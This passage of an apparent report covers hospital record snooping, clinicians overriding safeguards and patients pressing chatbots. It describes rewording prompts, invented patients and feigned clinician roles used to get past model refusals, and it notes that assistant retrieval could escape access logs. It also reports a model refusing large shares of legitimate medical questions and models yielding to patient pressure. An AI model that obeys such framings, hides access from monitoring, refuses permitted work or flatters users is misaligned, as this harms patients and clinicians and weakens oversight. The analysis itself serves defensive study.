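Staff look up relatives, co-workers and themselves more often than prominent patients. Bluesight's *2026 Privacy Trends* (2026) gives figures from the company's monitoring software, which more than 1,400 American healthcare sites use. Its customers reviewed nearly 200,000 cases of possible snooping in 2025. Of these, 28% involved a family member's record, 21% the employee's own, 17% a co-worker's and 10% a prominent patient's. The rest involved repeat offenders and other suspicious activity.

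These are reviewed cases, and many may have been innocent. The shares also depend on what the software can detect. It can easily match an employee with a patient who has the same surname or address, but it has no simple way to identify an employee's former partner. Such figures therefore probably understate how common snooping on former partners is.

Some of these employees mean well. NHS England describes a nurse who opened a friend's record to check blood test results because he was worried about the friend's health. The friend was still very distressed to find out. Bluesight notes that staff sometimes open a relative's chart to check on the relative's care or because the relative asked them to.

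An employee in a personal dispute may want to use the information against someone. Another of NHS England's examples is a health worker who opened the records of her ex-partner's family, found their new contact details and made nuisance calls to them. J. David Sims, who runs an IT security company, told The Hospitalist, an American medical publication, about health professionals who had looked up an ex-partner's new love interest or people they wanted to meet from dating websites. Such employees may need only an address or telephone number, which is usually among the first things in the chart.

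### Money, and cases with no known motive

A few employees try to sell what they find. In June 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, cautioned a healthcare worker who had tried to sell the Princess of Wales's medical records. Muncaster (2026) reported in *ICO Cautions Healthcare Worker After Princess of Wales Incident* that the worker was not prosecuted. A single chart can be worth selling if the patient is famous, but ordinary patients' details are worth more in bulk because a buyer can use them for fraud.

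A case in Texas looks more like the second kind. Bluesight reports that the Texas Health and Human Services Commission fired seven employees and referred them for prosecution after unauthorised access to 61,104 records. That averages about 8,700 records per person, probably too many to explain by curiosity about acquaintances. Bluesight does not give the motive, but it cites a Texas Tribune story about food stamp fraud, which would suggest the motive was money.

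Opening many records does not prove a financial motive, however. Bluesight also lists an employee of Harris Health, a public hospital system in Texas, who opened the records of 5,357 patients over ten years. That is about ten patients a week, which could be habitual browsing.

The motive is even less clear in a case from Florida. In October 2018 a woman complained to the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) that a stranger had contacted her after she received treatment at BayCare Health System. The stranger had photographs of her printed medical records and a video of someone scrolling through her chart. Investigators traced the access to the login of a former non-clinical employee of a doctors' practice. The login could open BayCare's records because the practice and BayCare shared patients. HHS (2025) announced that BayCare had paid $800,000 to settle the case and had agreed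 to two years of monitoring. The department calls the person a "malicious insider" but does not say what they wanted. Blackmail, a personal dispute and an attempt to expose poor security would all fit the facts.

The BayCare case also shows how broad the term "insider" can be. The login belonged to someone who had worked for a different organisation, and BayCare's managers may never have met them. HHS found that BayCare had potentially failed to set proper rules for who could access records and to review activity on its system regularly.

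At Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital in Washington state, 23 emergency department security guards allegedly used their own logins to open the records of 419 patients. The records included addresses, insurance details and some treatment notes. According to The Hospitalist, the hospital agreed to pay $240,000 without admitting guilt, and the regulator did not explain why the guards had looked. They may have been curious about the people they saw arriving. Paul Redding of Compliancy Group, a company that sells privacy compliance software, questioned why security guards had access to patient information at all.

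The guards did not have to bypass any controls. If the hospital had given them an assistant that followed their permissions exactly, it would have summarised those patients' charts for them.

### NHS England's measures in 2026

On 8 July 2026 Jim Mackey, NHS England's chief executive, sent every NHS trust a letter titled *Preventing unlawful access to patient records*. It introduced new guidance for staff, patients and the people who manage hospital data, and announced a campaign of posters and screensavers with the slogan "Don't let curiosity kill your career". Employers now had to consider reporting any unlawful access to the ICO and the police.

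In September Mackey went further and ordered trusts to suspend suspected snoopers immediately and cut off their access to systems during the investigation, according to Bennett (2026) in *Jim Mackey orders Nhs suspension for suspected snooping, 205 trusts warned*. Manga (2026), in *NHS Staff who Snoop on Patient Records face Immediate Suspension*, describes this as a "zero-tolerance" approach. The policy prevents a suspect from going back to the chart, but someone with a good explanation may spend weeks off work before anyone accepts it.

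The campaign warns staff about prison, but prosecution has been rare. ICO's *UK health sector warned to tackle medical record snooping* (2026) reports 16 prosecutions of healthcare staff in the past decade. Health organisations sent the ICO more than 300 reports of unauthorised access between January and mid-October 2026. A snooper who is caught is therefore much more likely to lose their job than to be prosecuted. In November the ICO asked more than 200 health leaders to personally assure it that their safeguards worked.

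Tougher penalties would most deter employees who weigh the risk before they look, but it is not clear how many do. The National Data Guardian, who advises on the confidentiality of health data in England, held conversations and workshops with staff to learn why they open records improperly. The resulting report, *Understanding inappropriate access to health and care records by staff* (2026), identifies nine themes, covering workplace culture and technology as well as individual behaviour, but by design it draws no firm conclusions.

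### Hard cases

The words "work reason" and "permission" in the definition of snooping can be unclear, for example when a nurse checks her own blood test on a ward computer. NHS England forbids this unless it is part of an authorised role and a local process, though she might assume she needs nobody's permission. Her chart may contain something her doctor has held back because it could harm her, or something confidential about another person. She can instead use the NHS App, which shows only what a clinician has approved for release.

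A nurse who looks at her own record is snooping under the definition, because permission must come from the organisation and she cannot give it to herself. But if she does not know the rule, she is not an adversary. Bluesight notes that employees often regard such access as harmless, so a clear explanation may be enough to stop many of them.

Access to a relative's record is harder to judge because hospitals have different rules. NHS England does not let staff use their work access to open a relative's chart, even if the relative has asked them to. The American medical centre in the email trial described below allowed it with prior written authorisation. An assistant could not tell which rule applies from the chart or the wording of a request.

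The most disputed case is a clinician who looks up a former patient to learn what happened. An emergency doctor who sent someone home with chest pain has a good reason to want to know whether it was a heart attack. *Doctors given new guidance on how to lawfully access health records* (Pye, 2026) reports that NHS England published guidance on accessing health records in July, and that a revised version followed in August after the British Medical Association, the doctors' trade union, asked for clarifications. The revised guidance still forbids opening a past patient's record out of curiosity, but it allows clinicians to review the outcome of care that they or their team provided if this is needed for safe, high-quality care and they follow local arrangements.

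The privacy group medConfidential thinks the revision went too far. In *NHS England makes another privacy mess (and will hide abuses from patients)*, it argues that snoopers hide among honest staff and that NHS England cannot tell them apart. It proposes asking whether the employee could sit beside the patient's bed, explain why they were reading the record, and be allowed to carry on. The emergency doctor would probably pass this test. The test helps a clinician decide whether to look, but it is less useful to an investigator, who has to rely on the clinician's account of the reason.

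Oliver McGowan was a teenager whose death in 2016 led to mandatory training for NHS staff. Dean (2026) reports in *Investigation into NHS staff over access to teenager's records* that at least five employees may have opened his records since his death. The NHS trust in Bristol was formally investigating two nurses and a nursing student, and had asked former employees why they looked. Someone who first heard of Oliver on a training course might sincerely say that they wanted to learn from his case. Under NHS England's guidance that would not be enough, because a person not involved in his care would need another authorised purpose, such as a safety investigation.

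### The email-warning trial

The best evidence on how snoopers react to being noticed comes from a large American academic medical centre. In *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access*, Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022) followed 444 professional medical staff whom the centre's monitoring system had flagged between 1 January and 31 July 2018. Each had opened the record of a patient they were not treating, without permission, and the centre later confirmed every case as a privacy breach.

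The centre emailed 219 of them on the night of the access. The email told them that the hospital had identified them as having opened a patient's record without a known work purpose, and that unauthorised access was a privacy violation. The other 225 received no email. Jiang and colleagues then counted how often each employee again opened a record without a known work purpose before the end of July.

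| Result | Warned by email | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 219 | 225 |
| Employees who did it again | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Repeat accesses | 4 | 326 |
| Repeat accesses to the same patient's record | 4 | 313 |
| Average accesses per employee, including the first | 1.02 | 2.45 |

Employees who were emailed a warning were 95% less likely to reoffend. Among those who weren't warned, 27% of repeat accesses came within ten days of the first, but 17% came after more than 90 days, so some employees stayed interested in a patient for months.

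Of the 326 repeat accesses in that group, 313 (96%) were to the same patient's record that the employee had first looked up. Most of these employees were following one person rather than browsing charts at random. This pattern fits an interest in a relative, a colleague or an ex-partner better than a plan to sell data, which would usually require records from many patients. A hospital could therefore prevent most repeat snooping by watching for employees who return to the same chart.

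There are several reasons for caution. Nick Culbertson, a co-author, worked for Protenus, a company that sells this kind of monitoring to hospitals, and so had an interest in a good result. The paper calls the trial nonrandomised but also describes the warned employees as "randomly selected", without explaining how. If the selection was not random, the two groups may have differed in ways that account for part of the gap. The description of the statistics includes a line about Medicaid costs at nonprofit and for-profit hospitals, which seems to come from another paper. The difference between 4 people and 90 is still too large to depend on the choice of statistical test.

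The medical centre also held off on disciplining employees until the trial was over, so the unwarned employees faced no response, some for up to seven months. Because the trial compared an email with no response, it cannot show whether an email works better or worse than suspending the employee. The comparison is still realistic for hospitals that rarely check their logs. Finally, the trial measured only what the monitoring system could detect, so a warned employee who asked a colleague to look instead would have counted as a success.

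### What an EHR assistant could change

The cases so far concern ordinary access to charts. Claims about what an EHR assistant would add are inferences from how these assistants work and how snoopers behave.

An employee who is curious about a crash victim would not need a jailbreak, since they can ask for the same summary as the treating doctor. Sims told The Hospitalist that staff often assume they may look at any data that comes up when they click on it. They could easily assume they may also ask any question that the assistant answers.

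The assistant would save little effort for someone who wants an ex-partner's address, but much more for someone who wants the full story behind a news report. It could also help employees like those in the email trial, who kept returning to one patient's record. They could ask what had changed since they last looked, and if an agent could send updates automatically, a single request might replace months of lookups.

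Searching across many charts would be a larger change, because a snooper normally needs to know the patient's name. An assistant that can search the whole hospital in plain language could find a patient from a description, such as a teenager who arrived after yesterday's bus crash, or list the hospital employees who had attended a particular clinic. It could also help someone collect records to sell, although the Harris Health employee reached thousands of patients without one. The risk depends on how the assistant is designed. Duke's Scout works on one chart at a time, while the agent at Keio University Hospital had tools for querying the hospital's database.

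An assistant might also make snooping harder to notice. NHS England's guidance for data managers, *Stopping unlawful access to records guidance for IG professionals*, lists warning signs such as an employee opening the record of a colleague, a neighbour, a well-known person or someone who has died. To find these signs, the hospital needs a log that shows which employee viewed which patient's record. If an assistant retrieves the notes through a separate software connection, the employee may read a summary without opening the chart. The log might then name the assistant instead of the employee, or record the event in a form that the monitoring software does not recognise. NHS England already warns that logs may be spread over several systems when organisations share records or connect their software.

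In the email trial, warnings could go out only after the monitoring system had flagged the first access. If a hospital's software overlooks summaries, a snooper who uses the assistant will get no warning, like the trial's unwarned group, 40% of whom snooped again.

In some cases the assistant could make snooping riskier. A log entry for an opened chart can have many innocent explanations, but a saved question about whether a brother-in-law has ever had an HIV test is much harder to explain. Saved questions would help catch people who act on impulse and type exactly what they want to know. A more careful employee would ask for a general summary and look for the answer in it.

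## Clinicians who override or avoid safeguards

Doctors who dismiss a drug warning to finish a prescription, or who reword a question after a model refuses to answer, are usually trying to treat a patient. Snoopers also use a valid login to get past safeguards, but for a different purpose.

A clinician overrides an alert by going ahead with an order despite a computer warning. A clinician uses a workaround by avoiding a safeguard to get legitimate work done, such as by pasting notes into a public chatbot because the hospital's own is slow. Whether either makes the clinician an adversary depends on what the hospital permits and what the clinician knows. Researchers have studied overrides for more than twenty years but know much less about what clinicians do when a language model refuses a request, so drug alerts are the best available comparison.

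### Override rates for drug alerts

When a doctor orders a drug in the EHR, software checks the order against the patient's chart. It may warn that the drug interacts with another one, that the patient is allergic to it, or that the dose is too high for someone with weak kidneys. The doctor can usually continue after giving a reason.

Doctors override most drug-drug interaction alerts. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), a meta-analysis of 16 studies, puts the average override rate at 90% (95% confidence interval: 85% to 95%). The rate was high even where hospitals had cut the number of alerts. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) reviewed 44 studies in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* and calculated an average of 79.8%. Across 34 studies from Asia, Europe and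 the United States, the rate ranged from 55% to 98%.

Override rates vary widely between studies. The 2024 meta-analysis reports an I² of 100%, which means that essentially all of this variation is estimated to be real and not due to chance, so the 90% figure may not describe any particular hospital. Some of the variation probably comes from the alerts themselves, because a system that warns about every theoretical interaction gives doctors more alerts to dismiss. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) studied primary care practices that had screened out many unimportant alerts. Prescribers there accepted 40% of 24,849 interaction alerts over three years.

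Drug alerts are still useful. A review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, found moderate evidence that they reduce medication errors and weaker evidence that they prevent harm to patients.

### What a 90% override rate can mean

Suppose two doctors each see 100 alerts, of which 10 are warranted, meaning the doctor should change the order. Each doctor overrides 90 alerts.

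| | Careful doctor | Careless doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Warranted alerts accepted | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Unwarranted alerts overridden | 90 of 90 | 80 of 90 |
| Override rate | 90% | 90% |
| Share of overrides that were appropriate | 100% | 89% |

Two doctors can have the same override rate even if one makes no mistakes and the other overrides every warning that matters and changes ten orders that were fine. The rate alone therefore can't be used to identify misuse, or even poor judgement.

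Reviewing a sample of overrides is of limited help in telling the two doctors apart. Even the careless doctor's overrides were 89% appropriate, because so few alerts were warranted. The doctors differ in the share of warranted alerts they accepted, which a hospital can calculate only by reviewing accepted alerts as well as overridden ones.

The override rate is more informative when more of the alerts are warranted. If a doctor overrides more alerts than were unwarranted, the number of wrong overrides is at least the difference. Suppose a doctor overrides 90 of 100 alerts. If 10 alerts were warranted, all 90 overrides could be correct. If 30 were warranted, at least 20 overrides were wrong. A hospital therefore needs to know how accurate each type of alert is before it can interpret the rate.

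### Appropriate overrides and harm

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviews 23 studies of overrides. In many of them, clinicians or pharmacists checked a sample of overrides against patients' charts and guidelines. They usually judged more than 80% of allergy overrides appropriate. The share judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 84% for interaction alerts and from 12% to 87.5% for kidney alerts.

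The setting may explain some of this. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014) found that outpatient prescribers overrode 78.2% of 4,120 kidney alerts, and that only 29.4% of the 289 overrides reviewed were appropriate. The 87.5% figure comes from intensive care, where staff test patients' blood often and can adjust a dose within hours.

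Doctors who override the most alerts are not necessarily the worst prescribers. Slight and colleagues reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates and judged 68.2% of the overrides appropriate. The inappropriate ones exposed patients to risks such as very low blood pressure and heart damage. In the kidney study, prescribers who overrode fewer alerts made only slightly better decisions. A hospital that chose which staff to investigate by their override rates would spend much of its time on people whose decisions were mostly sound.

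Inappropriate overrides do seem to be dangerous. Poly and colleagues summarise an intensive care study by Wong and colleagues that counted both actual and potential harm from the drugs:

| Type of alert | Overrides judged appropriate | Harms per 100 appropriate overrides | Harms per 100 inappropriate overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 83.4% | 0.6 | 11.5 |
| Interaction | 82.0% | 2.0 | 11.4 |
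| Dose | 43.9% | 11.1 | 17.6 |
| Older patients | 14.3% | 0 | 11.1 |
| Kidney function | 87.5% | 0 | 30.8 |
| All types | not given | 2.74 | 16.5 |

The odds of harm were about six times as high after an inappropriate override. The override may not have caused all of the difference, because the sickest patients may both receive riskier prescriptions and suffer more complications. Only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed measured patient outcomes, so few other studies can resolve the question.

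The reasons doctors enter for overriding alerts are also weak evidence that the override was justified. Two of the most common are that they will monitor the patient and that the patient has tolerated the drug before. Poly and colleagues point out that nothing confirmed the doctors had done the monitoring. In one case, a doctor overrode an allergy alert for the antibiotic vancomycin, giving the reason that the patient had taken it without a reaction, and the patient developed a rash. The doctor may have believed the reason was true. Knowingly entering a false reason is different, because the hospital permits overrides on the condition that the reason is true.

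### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the tendency to dismiss warnings, relevant or not, after seeing too many. It is the usual explanation for high override rates, but researchers rarely measure it. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined a measure of alert fatigue, which was the number of alerts. Only three reported how many overrides were appropriate or inappropriate.

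Ray and colleagues argue that a tired doctor would dismiss all types of alert at similar rates. They cite a study in which interaction alerts had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides but not the highest override rate. The doctors in that study may have underestimated the severity of interactions in particular. If so, clearer warnings about severity could help more than fewer alerts. Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a lasting fall from an earlier baseline in the share of alerts that clinicians handle appropriately, after accounting for other causes.

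A doctor with alert fatigue may click past a warning without reading it, which is dangerous but does not make the doctor an adversary. In deliberate misuse, the overrides would probably be concentrated more narrowly, such as on one patient or, if a staff member were stealing controlled drugs, on a few medicines.

### How refusals differ from alerts

A drug alert usually leaves the decision to the clinician and records their reason. A model's refusal may leave no approved way to continue, so the clinician can only give up, look for the answer elsewhere or rephrase the question. The most similar drug alert is a hard stop, which blocks the order. Poly and colleagues recommend hard stops for the most dangerous interactions and gentler warnings for lower risks, but a model may refuse a harmless question as firmly as a dangerous one.

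Rewording also leaves a more ambiguous record than an override does. Suppose a pharmacist asks how much of a common painkiller would be fatal, and the model refuses. The pharmacist asks again, explaining that a patient has just arrived after an overdose. The log now contains a refused question followed by a justification, and it would look the same if someone had made up the patient to get the answer.

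Taken literally, the definition of a jailbreak covers both cases. But the honest pharmacist is giving the model information it needed, and the hospital presumably wants the model to answer. The dishonest user wants an answer that the hospital would refuse if it knew the facts. The hospital can often tell them apart by checking whether a patient like the one described arrived that day. A button that lets users continue after stating a reason, similar to break-the-glass access to restricted charts, would make these checks easier than searching through reworded prompts.

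### How often models refuse legitimate questions

If models almost never refused legitimate questions, a clinician who kept rewording prompts would look suspicious. Several tests suggest that refusals are rare. *HealMed* (2026) put open-ended medical questions to four models in nine languages. GPT-4o had the highest rate of explicit refusals, at 0.44%, mostly in Swahili and Zulu, and none of the four models refused a question in English. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026), which tested how models respond to false medical evidence, found no refusals in a sample of 1,600 answers, even for potentially hazardous questions.

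Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, behaved very differently. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, gave it and three other models eight sets of medical questions. It refused at least 8% of the questions in six of them:

| Question set | Questions | Refused by Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing rare diseases from symptoms (RareBench) | 1,122 | 99.4% |
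| Images of diseased tissue (PathVQA) | 171 | 41.5% |
| Findings of research papers (PubMedQA) | 1,000 | 20.0% |
| American medical licensing exam (MedQA) | 1,273 | 17.4% |
| Specialist exams, text only (MedXpertQA) | 2,450 | 12.4% |
| Specialist exams with images (MedXpertQA MM) | 400 | 8.0% |

On the four sets without images, GPT-5 refused no questions and two older Claude models refused at most 0.4%. Difficulty does not explain Fable 5's higher refusal rate, because all three other models correctly answered 215 of the 258 licensing questions that it refused or got wrong. Most of the questions it refused on that exam were about basic science, such as anatomy and pharmacology.

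For the rare diseases, Okonkwo and colleagues first asked the model to act as a decision support system for a specialist and to list ten possible diagnoses. It refused 1,115 times. When they removed the role and asked again in plainer words, it still refused 1,011 of the 1,115. A doctor who tried the same rewording would have succeeded about one time in eleven. The model rejected nearly all cases from a collection dominated by inherited metabolic disorders, such as phenylketonuria, which many countries screen newborns for.

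Fable 5 requests are checked by classifiers, smaller AI systems that block anything that looks like a restricted biology task. In its August 2026 update, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic explains that it knew the classifiers would block many legitimate questions but accepted this because misuse of the model in biology could be catastrophic. Okonkwo and colleagues could not confirm that the classifiers caused the refusals they saw. Anthropic says blocked requests go to a less capable model, but in Okonkwo and colleagues' tests, all 1,945 refused questions came back under Fable 5's name, with no sign that another model had answered.

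These figures describe the safeguards soon after launch, and a hospital using a later version may see fewer refusals. The questions came from exams and research collections and went directly to the model, without the instructions or patient data that a hospital's software would add. The figures are therefore a poor estimate of how often the model would refuse a doctor at work. They do show that a safeguard against one kind of adversary, here someone seeking help with a biological weapon, can block many people who are nothing like that adversary.

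A model that refuses more harmless requests is not necessarily safer. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares 72 models that received instructions for a robot caring for patients. On average, the models refused 11.9% of harmless instructions, and their refusal rates for these did not correlate significantly with how well they avoided harmful ones. Within some families of already cautious models, however, the more conservative versions refused more harmless instructions.

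Counting refusals can also miss excessive caution. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026) examines models that check treatment recommendations from tumour boards, groups of specialists who discuss cancer patients. Such a model may respond but label a partly supported recommendation as unsupported. A clinician who disregards that answer may rely on the model less next time, even though there was no refusal to bypass.

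### Unapproved AI tools

A clinician who cannot get an answer from the hospital's model can use an outside one. This bypasses the refusal, but also the hospital's access limits and logs, and it may send patient data to a company that has no contract to protect it.

In October 2026, Johns Hopkins notified 3,182 patients after a worker uploaded their data to an unapproved AI tool (Diaz, 2026, *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data*). According to *Johns Hopkins Bayview Reports Data Breach Affecting More Than 3,100 Patients* (2026), the file was a spreadsheet about admissions and treatment between May and September. It may have included names, record numbers, departments and medications, but not Social Security numbers. The medical center found the upload during an internal review, had the employee delete the conversation and the file, and asked the AI company to delete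 its copy.

The employee's reason is not public. A spreadsheet of departments and medications would be more useful for an administrative task, such as sorting or counting, than for looking into one patient. The upload exposed more people than most snoopers do over several years.

The purpose is clearer in a case from Washington State. *AI工具潛藏醫療隱私危機 美醫療單位員工違規上傳病患資料* (葉, 2026) summarises reports that an employee of a state mental health facility repeatedly used a personal ChatGPT account to draft case summaries. The text included patients' names, diagnoses and medications, and the state wrote to the families of 12 patients. Drafting is also one of the main uses of the approved assistant at Saint-Luc in Brussels, so the employee was apparently doing ordinary work with the wrong tool.

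Research staff have made similar uploads. In June 2026, employees at Weill Cornell Medicine in New York put radiology information into AI tools, against the institution's policy. The institution did not find out until 6 September. The information included record numbers and clinical details but no names. Loma Linda University Health (2026) disclosed that someone had "inadvertently" uploaded a patient file to an outside AI platform during an approved study. If the upload was inadvertent, that person was not an adversary, even though patient data left the hospital in much the same way.

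Surveys suggest that the known cases are a small fraction of the total. 葉 cites a HIPAA Journal survey in which 40% of hospital employees had seen colleagues use unapproved AI tools and 20% admitted using them. These answers do not show how many people entered patient data, because someone who only asked a public chatbot to explain a drug's side effects would count as a user.

Some unapproved AI tools can act without anyone opening them. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026), an Axios report on unauthorised agents, cites a survey of 250 people responsible for security and AI strategy in healthcare, 72% of whom said that AI tools or agents were in use without formal approval from the IT department. The survey was for Imprivata, a company that sells digital security. A department that bought software without asking IT would count, as would a doctor acting alone.

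Bettelheim also describes a 2024 case from Ontario in which an AI note-taking agent joined a meeting of hospital physicians through a recurring calendar invitation. It transcribed a discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to the 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital. Nothing in this account suggests that anyone meant to disclose the information.

USA Health, a health system in Alabama, gives staff approved AI tools and stops text from reaching ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini if it appears to contain patient information. The block covers only machines that USA Health owns, so an employee could still type the same text into a chatbot on a personal phone.

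### Bending rules for patients

Clinicians also break rules because they think a patient will benefit. In *Physician Manipulation of Reimbursement Rules for Patients*, Wynia and colleagues (2000) asked 720 American physicians how often in the previous year they had helped patients get insurance coverage by exaggerating the severity of a condition, changing the diagnosis on a bill or reporting symptoms the patient did not have. Thirty-nine percent said they had used at least one of these tactics "sometimes" or more often.

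Physicians who believed that good care required them to game the system were more likely to do it, as were those whose patients had asked them to deceive an insurer. Greater worry about prosecution for fraud made no significant difference. The survey is old and relies on what physicians were willing to admit, but it suggests that threats have little effect on people who think they are doing the right thing.

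A doctor might use a clinical model for the same practice, asking it to draft a letter that makes a patient's back pain sound worse than the chart supports. The model adds little by the easier-route test, because the doctor can ask for an accurate letter and change two sentences by hand. The larger risk is that the exaggeration remains in the chart, where another clinician's assistant may later repeat it as fact in a summary.

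### Adversaries or signs of bad design

A clinician with good intentions can still be an adversary. Some of the people described above are, and others are not:

| What the clinician does | Adversary? |
|---|---|
| Overrides an alert and gives an honest reason | No, because the hospital permits it |
| Rewords a refused question and adds true information | Usually not, unless the hospital has forbidden the request itself |
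| Enters a false reason or invents a patient | Yes, if done to get past a restriction |
| Knowingly puts patient data into a forbidden AI tool | Yes, even to finish ordinary work |
| Uploads a patient file by mistake | No |

The case for treating all clinicians who override or avoid safeguards as adversaries is that software cannot detect motives. If a model accepts any plausible clinical explanation, a person with bad intentions only has to supply one. The harm can also be the same, since a patient's records are exposed whether the employee who sent them to an outside company was malicious or just busy. And a hospital that excuses every well-meant workaround will find it hard to discipline anyone else for the same act.

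The case for blaming the design is that many clinicians are right to override or avoid safeguards. Reviewers have found most overrides appropriate for several types of alert, and a doctor whose model refuses to discuss a metabolic disorder should look for the answer elsewhere. Punishment could also make the problem harder to detect, because a nurse who expects to be disciplined for rewording a prompt may switch to a personal phone, where the hospital has no log.

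Malicious attempts to get around a safeguard are harder to find when it often blocks legitimate work. A hospital can measure how often this happens by reviewing a sample of refusals. Suppose clinicians push past a model's refusals 1,000 times a month, and five of those attempts are malicious. An investigator who checks attempts at random will find a malicious one about once in 200 tries. If the hospital corrects the worst refusals and honest attempts fall from 995 to 95, the investigator will find one about once in 20. Reducing mistaken refusals would therefore be worthwhile even if the hospital cared only about catching adversaries.

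Better design will not remove every workaround. The Johns Hopkins employee might have used a public tool out of habit, or because it worked better, even if an approved one had been available. But once staff have a practical approved tool and know the rule, lack of an alternative is no longer a good explanation for putting patients' names into a public chatbot.

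## Patients who try to get past a chatbot's limits

Patients who reword a refused question may be adding a fact that the chatbot needed, as the pharmacist with the overdose case did. Others can type almost the same words to try to get something the service should not give them, such as a false sick note, an appointment ahead of sicker people or a means of harming themselves.

### Worry, cost and distrust

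Many people ask a chatbot because a doctor is hard to reach. In a March 2026 UK survey of more than 2,000 people, reported by Pharmacy Business, 15% had consulted a chatbot about their health instead of arranging to see a GP. *What's Up, Doc?* (Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) gives the cost of care as another reason. These people were trying to avoid seeing a doctor, so if the chatbot tells them to see one, they may well ask again.

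Shame can also lead patients to try to get past a chatbot's limits. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Patients Are Seeking Illicit Drug Advice from AI* describes people who ask chatbots about drug use because they feel too stigmatised to ask a clinician. It argues that a blanket refusal pushes them towards less reliable sources, and it separates questions that seek safety, such as how to check a drug for fentanyl, from questions that seek help with a crime, such as how to manufacture a drug.

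Some patients keep pressing a chatbot because its answer is unlike what they expect from a doctor. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), a study in urban India, several participants felt that a consultation without a prescription had little value. To one participant, a chatbot that offered options was less believable than a typical doctor. A patient with these expectations might keep asking for medicine after the chatbot has correctly advised rest.

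A patient may also have no argument. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) tests whether models change a diagnosis to please the patient. It includes a simulated patient who has only a gut feeling that the doctor is wrong and keeps asking whether the model is sure. If the model gives in, the patient gets a worse diagnosis even though nobody tried to deceive the model.

Patients, like clinicians, can be adversaries even when their motives are good. A patient who invents a television scene to get a rash diagnosed is an adversary, though a fairly harmless one, if they know the chatbot is restricted from diagnosing. Simply asking again does not make a patient an adversary.

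### One account and one record

Most patients have ordinary computer skills, one account and access to their own record. They can try to persuade the chatbot or lie to it, but they can do little else unless the service accepts uploaded documents, which could carry hidden instructions.

The person harmed is therefore often the patient, who may act on a bad answer, but it can also be someone else. Paruchuri and colleagues describe a parent who wanted to perform a medical procedure on a child at home. The chatbot correctly said that only professionals should do it, but then explained how. A parent with proxy access to a child's account could ask a hospital's chatbot the same thing.

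Patients can get most of the answers a hospital's chatbot is forbidden to give more easily elsewhere. For example, a patient who wants a diagnosis can ask a public chatbot without signing in to anything. The hospital's chatbot might give a better answer because it can read the patient's record, and the patient might trust it more because it comes from the hospital. That trust would make an unsafe answer more dangerous.

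Someone looking for a means of self-harm can also search elsewhere, so a refusal alone may protect them very little. A hospital can have a clinician contact them, which a public website usually cannot do. In *Nurses’ experiences of text-based digital triage at primary healthcare centres in Sweden*, nurses who handled written requests said they telephoned patients whenever they suspected a risk of suicide. But with the version of Emmie whose transcripts care teams cannot read, no clinician would know to call unless the software alerted one.

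A patient who tries to get past a chatbot's limits may still need care more than suspicion. The University of Oxford describes SIM-VAIL, a test that simulates users with conditions such as depression, mania and psychosis. Some of these users try to make the chatbot endorse risky actions. The researchers scored 810 conversations with nine models for clinical risk to the user.

### What real users do

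Paruchuri and colleagues studied about 11,000 real health conversations with general-purpose chatbots, taken from two public collections of logs. A model sorted the 25,000 user messages into types that two clinicians had helped define.

Users sent only one message in 55% of conversations and at least four in 18%. Disagreement or negative emotion appeared in 1.99% of conversations, or roughly 220. Users who disagreed once often did so again, perhaps to correct a mistake or to get past the chatbot's limits by persisting.

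Leading questions were much more common than arguments. A user might ask whether a particular drug will work for their condition, instead of asking which treatment is best. Such questions made up about 23% of messages seeking a treatment recommendation. Two clinicians each reviewed 75 of them. One judged that 26 asked about an inappropriate treatment and the other judged that 28 did, but they agreed on only 18. A hospital should therefore expect many more patients to suggest a bad treatment than to argue, and its own clinicians may disagree about which suggestions are bad.

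Some users also pretended to be clinicians to get around a chatbot's restrictions. Paruchuri and colleagues do not say how many, and counting them would be difficult because a real doctor or medical student could send the same message.

The 2% figure probably understates how often people try to get past a chatbot's limits. Paruchuri and colleagues removed toxic and fictional conversations from the data, so the count may exclude users who became abusive after a refusal or disguised a question as a story. Users may also have behaved better if they knew that others would read their messages. The rate could differ on a hospital portal, where patients sign in under their own names.

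Incorrect or missing facts are a bigger problem than arguments, and most are probably not attempts to deceive. The University of Würzburg's *Medical Information Provided to AI Is Often Incomplete* (2026) describes an experiment in which 500 people wrote symptom reports for what they believed was either a doctor or a chatbot. Reports for the chatbot were about 10% shorter (229 characters versus 256) and less useful for judging urgency. The researchers suggest this is because people doubt a machine will understand their particular case, or worry about privacy.

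A patient who misremembers a test result could mislead a chatbot more than one who argues with it. *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities* tested five models on medical exam questions and found that misleading context often reduced their accuracy more than directly suggesting a wrong answer did. In the worst case, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 91.2% to 13.5%.

### Four turns of pressure

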